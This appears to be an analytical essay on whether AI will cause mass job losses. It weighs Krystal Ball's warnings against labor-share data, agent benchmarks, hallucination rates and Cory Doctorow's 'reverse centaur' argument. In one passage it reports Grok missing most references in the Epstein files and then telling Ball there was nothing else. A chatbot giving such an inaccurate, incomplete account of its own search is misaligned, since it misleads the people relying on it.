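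Sanders's staff report of October 2025 focused on workers. It proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and laws giving workers at least 20% of the stock and 45% of the board seats at large corporations. It also describes broader harm than Ball does, with fast-food and counter workers at the top of the list. But its headline estimate, that nearly 100 million American jobs could be lost in ten years, deserves little weight. The staff got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks in the government's job descriptions machines could do, and they acknowledged the method's limits. Even if a machine could do a task, an employer might not pay for it to do so.

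### The falling labor share

The labor share fits Ball's argument better than any other statistic. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In an economy of about $33 trillion, one percentage point is about $330 billion a year, or around $2,000 per worker.

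Showing that AI is responsible is much harder. Sanders's own staff trace the problem back to 1973, and most of the years since then came before ChatGPT. By their figures, productivity has risen by 150% since 1973 and corporate profits by more than 370%, while average real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. The wage figures overstate the decline because they leave out managers and benefits.

Inflation is another possible explanation. If prices rise faster than wages, profits take a larger share of income even without AI. Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to April 2026, which Ball blamed on the Iran war and on companies that raise prices by more than their costs increase.

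AI may also lower the labor share without replacing anybody. A chipmaker like Nvidia earns enormous profits with relatively few employees. Gross domestic income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out. Nobody gets to spend that part, and it grows as companies fill data centers with chips they soon have to replace. This would fit the view of the economist Jed Kolko, who in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) sees the effects of AI in stock prices, investment and electricity demand, but not very much in labor markets. So the owners may already be gaining from AI, mostly through the building boom and not yet through layoffs.

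### Can workers gain from automation?

A fall in labor's share of income doesn't have to make workers poorer. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that they can gain even from widespread automation because some tasks still need people.

Suppose a contract takes a lawyer an hour of research and an hour of negotiation, and the client pays $200, so she earns $100 an hour. Then AI does the research for $10, and she can finish a contract every hour. If competition brings the price down to $150, she earns $140 an hour after paying for the AI, 40% more than before. Her share of the price has dropped from 100% to 93%, but she and the client are both better off. If the price falls below $110, she earns less than she used to.

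The example assumes that AI doesn't learn to negotiate as well and that the lawyer works for herself. If she is an employee, her firm might go on paying her $100 an hour and keep the other $40. Ball's point about weak unions matters here. Jones's argument shows there can be more to share, but how much of it workers get depends partly on their bargaining power.

It also depends on the government, and the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards thinks this gets too little attention. In Pitchfork Economics' *AI Job Loss Is Real. The Catastrophe Is Optional*, she recalls that the American economy lost 22.5 million jobs in the first five weeks of the pandemic, more than any single estimate of AI job losses she had seen. (The figure from Sanders's staff is higher, but spread over ten years.) Unemployment support and direct payments helped people get by and helped the job market recover. She doesn't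 expect AI to create a permanently idle class, according to Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, but she still wants the government to repair the safety net.

The pandemic is an encouraging precedent but not a very close one. Many of those jobs came back when businesses reopened, so the money only had to last until then. American unemployment insurance also normally requires past earnings, so a graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim it. Edwards's answer would need new programs for the people Ball worries about most.

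Ball would presumably ask who would pass them if the owners of AI have as much political power as she fears. Congress did pass generous support in 2020, under a Republican president, but millions of people had lost their jobs within a few weeks. A gradual fall in graduate hiring puts much less pressure on Congress to act.

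## Whether AI can do what its makers say

In November 2025, Ball was unsure how good AI would get. She said on Breaking Points that chatbots had been a shock when they first came out but had "not really improved that much" since. Each new version of ChatGPT seemed to her only modestly better than the last, and she said chatbots still made things up all the time. Nor, in her view, had AI agents been the "game changer" for office work that they were supposed to be. But she also said that the people building AI thought very differently about its future, and that "we have to take that seriously".

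These views are compatible, because one is about the products she had tried and the other is about what the companies want to build. A weak product is poor evidence about a plan backed by hundreds of billions of dollars. She feared job losses whether or not the plan worked, because she thought employers were already hiring less in the expectation that it would. She admitted that a chatbot's wrong answers make it tempting to conclude that the technology will never have much effect, and she hoped that was true but didn't claim to know it.

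Ball hoped AI would stall short of AGI, as self-driving cars seemed to have done when they got most of the way and then struggled with the "last mile". She considered AGI a "looming disaster for humanity", so a stall was the best case she could imagine. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, similarly told Platformer that the last mile of human labor will resist automation. But when Ball spoke, Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities, though they had arrived years later than the industry promised. If office work goes the same way, people will get a few extra years to prepare, which would help but is much less than Ball hoped for.

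### Agents since November 2025

Ball's verdict on agents was fair when she gave it. A month earlier, Mazeika and colleagues had introduced the Remote Labor Index in a paper of the same name. The test gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and Ball's remark about agents quickly went out of date.

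METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Ball had looked for exponential improvement and not seen it, but METR has measured it, at least in software.

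These results don't directly show whether AI can do a whole job. A model that succeeds only half the time on a 27-hour task needs somebody to check its work. A freelance project comes with a brief and an end point, whereas a junior analyst also sits in meetings and deals with requests that nobody has written down properly. Google's James Manyika told Platformer that it is much easier to automate a task than a job. That is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will disappear soon. Beginners could still find fewer openings, because a team that can hand four in ten projects to AI may not need its next recruit.

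### Invented answers

Her complaint about made-up answers has held up much better. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it can't answer a question correctly. In November 2026 the firm put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available. Its October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

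A rate of 59% means that when a model doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and declines to answer the rest. It doesn't mean that most of the model's answers are wrong. A model with that rate that gets 70 questions out of 100 right answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declines to answer 12. A weaker model that gets only 40 right, with a rate of 30%, also gives 18 wrong answers. Google's low figures suggest that developers can reduce the rate.

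A made-up number in a spreadsheet is a problem for an employer because it looks just like a real one. Ball's own example was an omission. She had asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for every reference to Trump in newly released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It found only the three emails that Democrats had already published, and when she pressed it, it replied that there was nothing else. The hallucination rate doesn't cover omissions like this, and they may be harder to catch, since the person checking has to do the search again.

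Enjeti, who used ChatGPT for personal finance, similarly complained that it got mortgage calculations wrong "all the time" and had once named the wrong Super Bowl winner. He still found it useful for sums he could have done in Excel.

### From doubting agents to believing in AGI

By late February 2026 Ball had apparently changed her mind and decided that AGI already existed. That was probably an overstatement, because nine months later the best agent still fell short of professionals on 59% of freelance projects.

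In November Ball described AGI as a looming disaster, and in February she said it had arrived, yet American unemployment was still low in June. Either AGI hadn't arrived, or its arrival isn't enough to cause the disaster because companies first have to work out how to use it.

Zach Exley, the former Sanders adviser, offered an explanation for the delay when he came on Breaking Points in May. Playing devil's advocate, Ball told him that many people on the left saw the talk of replacing workers as a marketing gimmick to justify AI companies' valuations, and asked why he was so sure that AI was more than a "glorified Google search". Exley replied that the remaining obstacles were mundane. He said AI agents had poor memories and couldn't reliably use a screen and keyboard. According to Exley, his own agent did the work of a ten-person software team for $100 a month but couldn't buy him a plane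 ticket because it couldn't click the submit button.

He expected developers to fix all this within a few years. An AI would then join a company's video meetings and work with every employee at once, until the chief executive realized that the employees were no longer needed. Anyone who could work from home during the pandemic would be replaceable.

Exley knows these tools well, and the jump in the freelance scores fits his view that agents were close to becoming much more useful. But his list of obstacles leaves out invented answers, which better memory or mouse control might not fix. He also moves very quickly from an AI that can do the tasks to a company with no staff.

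### Cory Doctorow and the reverse centaur

Ball and Ryan Grim discussed AI hype with Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, in an interview about his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. The interview probably dates from around June 2026, when he was citing the same figures while promoting the book elsewhere. Video Highlight's machine-made summary, *Krystal & Ryan SPAR Over AI Hype w "Enshitification" Author*, names no speaker except Doctorow, and the title could mean that the hosts argued with him or with each other. Someone countered the skeptical case with recent AI achievements. Ball's other comments that year make her a likely candidate, but it could just as well have been Grim.

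In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) argues that some people love working with AI while others find it hellish because of who is in charge. A centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as a cyclist or someone using a spell-checker. A reverse centaur is a person who has to assist a machine and work at its pace. In Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, he gives Amazon's warehouses as an example and says that the most automated ones have three times the injuries of other warehouses.

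He applies the idea to a hospital with ten radiologists, who cost $3 million a year in total and each review a hundred X-rays a day. The hospital could pay another $1 million for an AI that occasionally suggests a second look, which would make care better and more expensive. But he thinks AI companies want to sell hospitals on firing nine of the radiologists, saving $2.7 million, and having the tenth approve the AI's reports and take the blame when a patient dies.

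Doctorow wildly exaggerates when he describes the one remaining radiologist clicking "OK" a hundred times a minute. By his own numbers, that person would have a thousand X-rays to review in a day, or about two a minute. That is still bad, because each of the original ten radiologists had nearly five minutes per image. Doctorow concedes that real radiologists are scarce enough to resist this for now.

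Ball doesn't explain how bad chatbots could lead to mass layoffs. Doctorow does, with the reverse centaur, which an employer could adopt without waiting for AGI. Beginners would do especially badly, because the person who stays has to be able to catch the mistakes. On his blog, Pluralistic, Doctorow says that chatbots write useful code full of errors, some obvious and some subtle, so using them reliably takes skill and expertise. He isn't against the technology itself, and uses a chatbot on his own computer to check his spelling.

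He told Democracy Now! that the industry had spent $1.4 trillion on AI, twice the total of a year earlier, and was earning at most $50 billion a year. The comparison is a bit unfair because it sets several years of spending against one year of revenue. Counting only the latest year's spending lowers the ratio from 28:1 to 14:1, which is still terrible. He added that each new customer increases the losses, whereas the early web made more money with every user. The losses may be a reason to sell the shares, but they don't show what AI can or can't do, because a company can lose money on a very capable product.

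### Do warnings help to sell AI?

Doctorow also thinks that critics who predict mass replacement are advertising for the industry. In This Is Hell!'s *How To Think About AI Before It’s Too Late*, he said that if people accept that AI can do their jobs, "we help them sell AI". He would rather they said that their boss is gullible enough to replace them with an AI that can't do their jobs. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a related charge in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), calling the AI leaders' own warnings misleading.

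This is a fair criticism of some of what Ball says. When she repeats the builders' goals as a reason for alarm, she also repeats their pitch to investors. But her point that companies were cutting back on hiring before they knew how to replace anybody is very close to what Doctorow wants critics to say. Telling workers that AI can't do their jobs is also risky if AI might be able to in two years.

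Recent results in mathematics undercut some of the skeptical case. Doctorow calls language models word-guessing programs, and the interview summary contrasts statistical guessing with real reasoning. The summary also includes the claim, presumably his, that AI only extends what mathematicians have long done with computers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Some of the new AI proofs have also passed a proof checker, a program that rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before, so they are valid reasoning even if one calls the process that produced them guessing.

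In the summary, someone also argues that each new model takes more input for less improvement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Together with the freelance and METR results, this makes diminishing returns hard to defend. Doctorow calls the algorithms that companies want to replace workers with "substandard", but that description is also out of date for the four in ten freelance projects where the best agent matches a professional.

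His point about control doesn't depend on any of this. In the podcast interview *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), he argues that the investment bubble and the new arrangements of work matter more than what the technology can do. Merchant supports him on the arrangements of work in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), writing that AI has so far mostly made workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. Mathematics may be a misleading guide to office work, because a market analysis has no proof checker and someone has to read it, possibly in 30 seconds.

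### Planning without knowing

The Breaking Points interview arrived at an argument similar to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to believe in God even if you're unsure, because the consequences of being wrong could be so severe. The equivalent argument for AI is that society should plan for job losses now, even if the fears turn out to be exaggerated. Center for Humane Technology's *Enough Debate about the AI Jobpocalypse* (2026) makes a similar case, complaining that people trade forecasts while no one acts.

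The wager works well for measures that would be useful anyway, such as the better safety net Edwards wants, but less well for drastic steps that depend on one forecast. A student who gives up on accounting because of a prediction about 2030 loses a career if the prediction is wrong, and building Exley's new economic system would be a lot of unnecessary work if the collapse never came.

Doctorow's own remedy passes the test, since workers could use it whether AI is brilliant or mediocre. He wants them to bargain with all the employers in an industry at once, as Hollywood's writers did in their 2023 strike. He calls the writers the only people who have really beaten back AI at work. But he says they could bargain this way because their guilds were powerful enough to win an exemption from the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law. Junior analysts have no such exemption, and most have no union.
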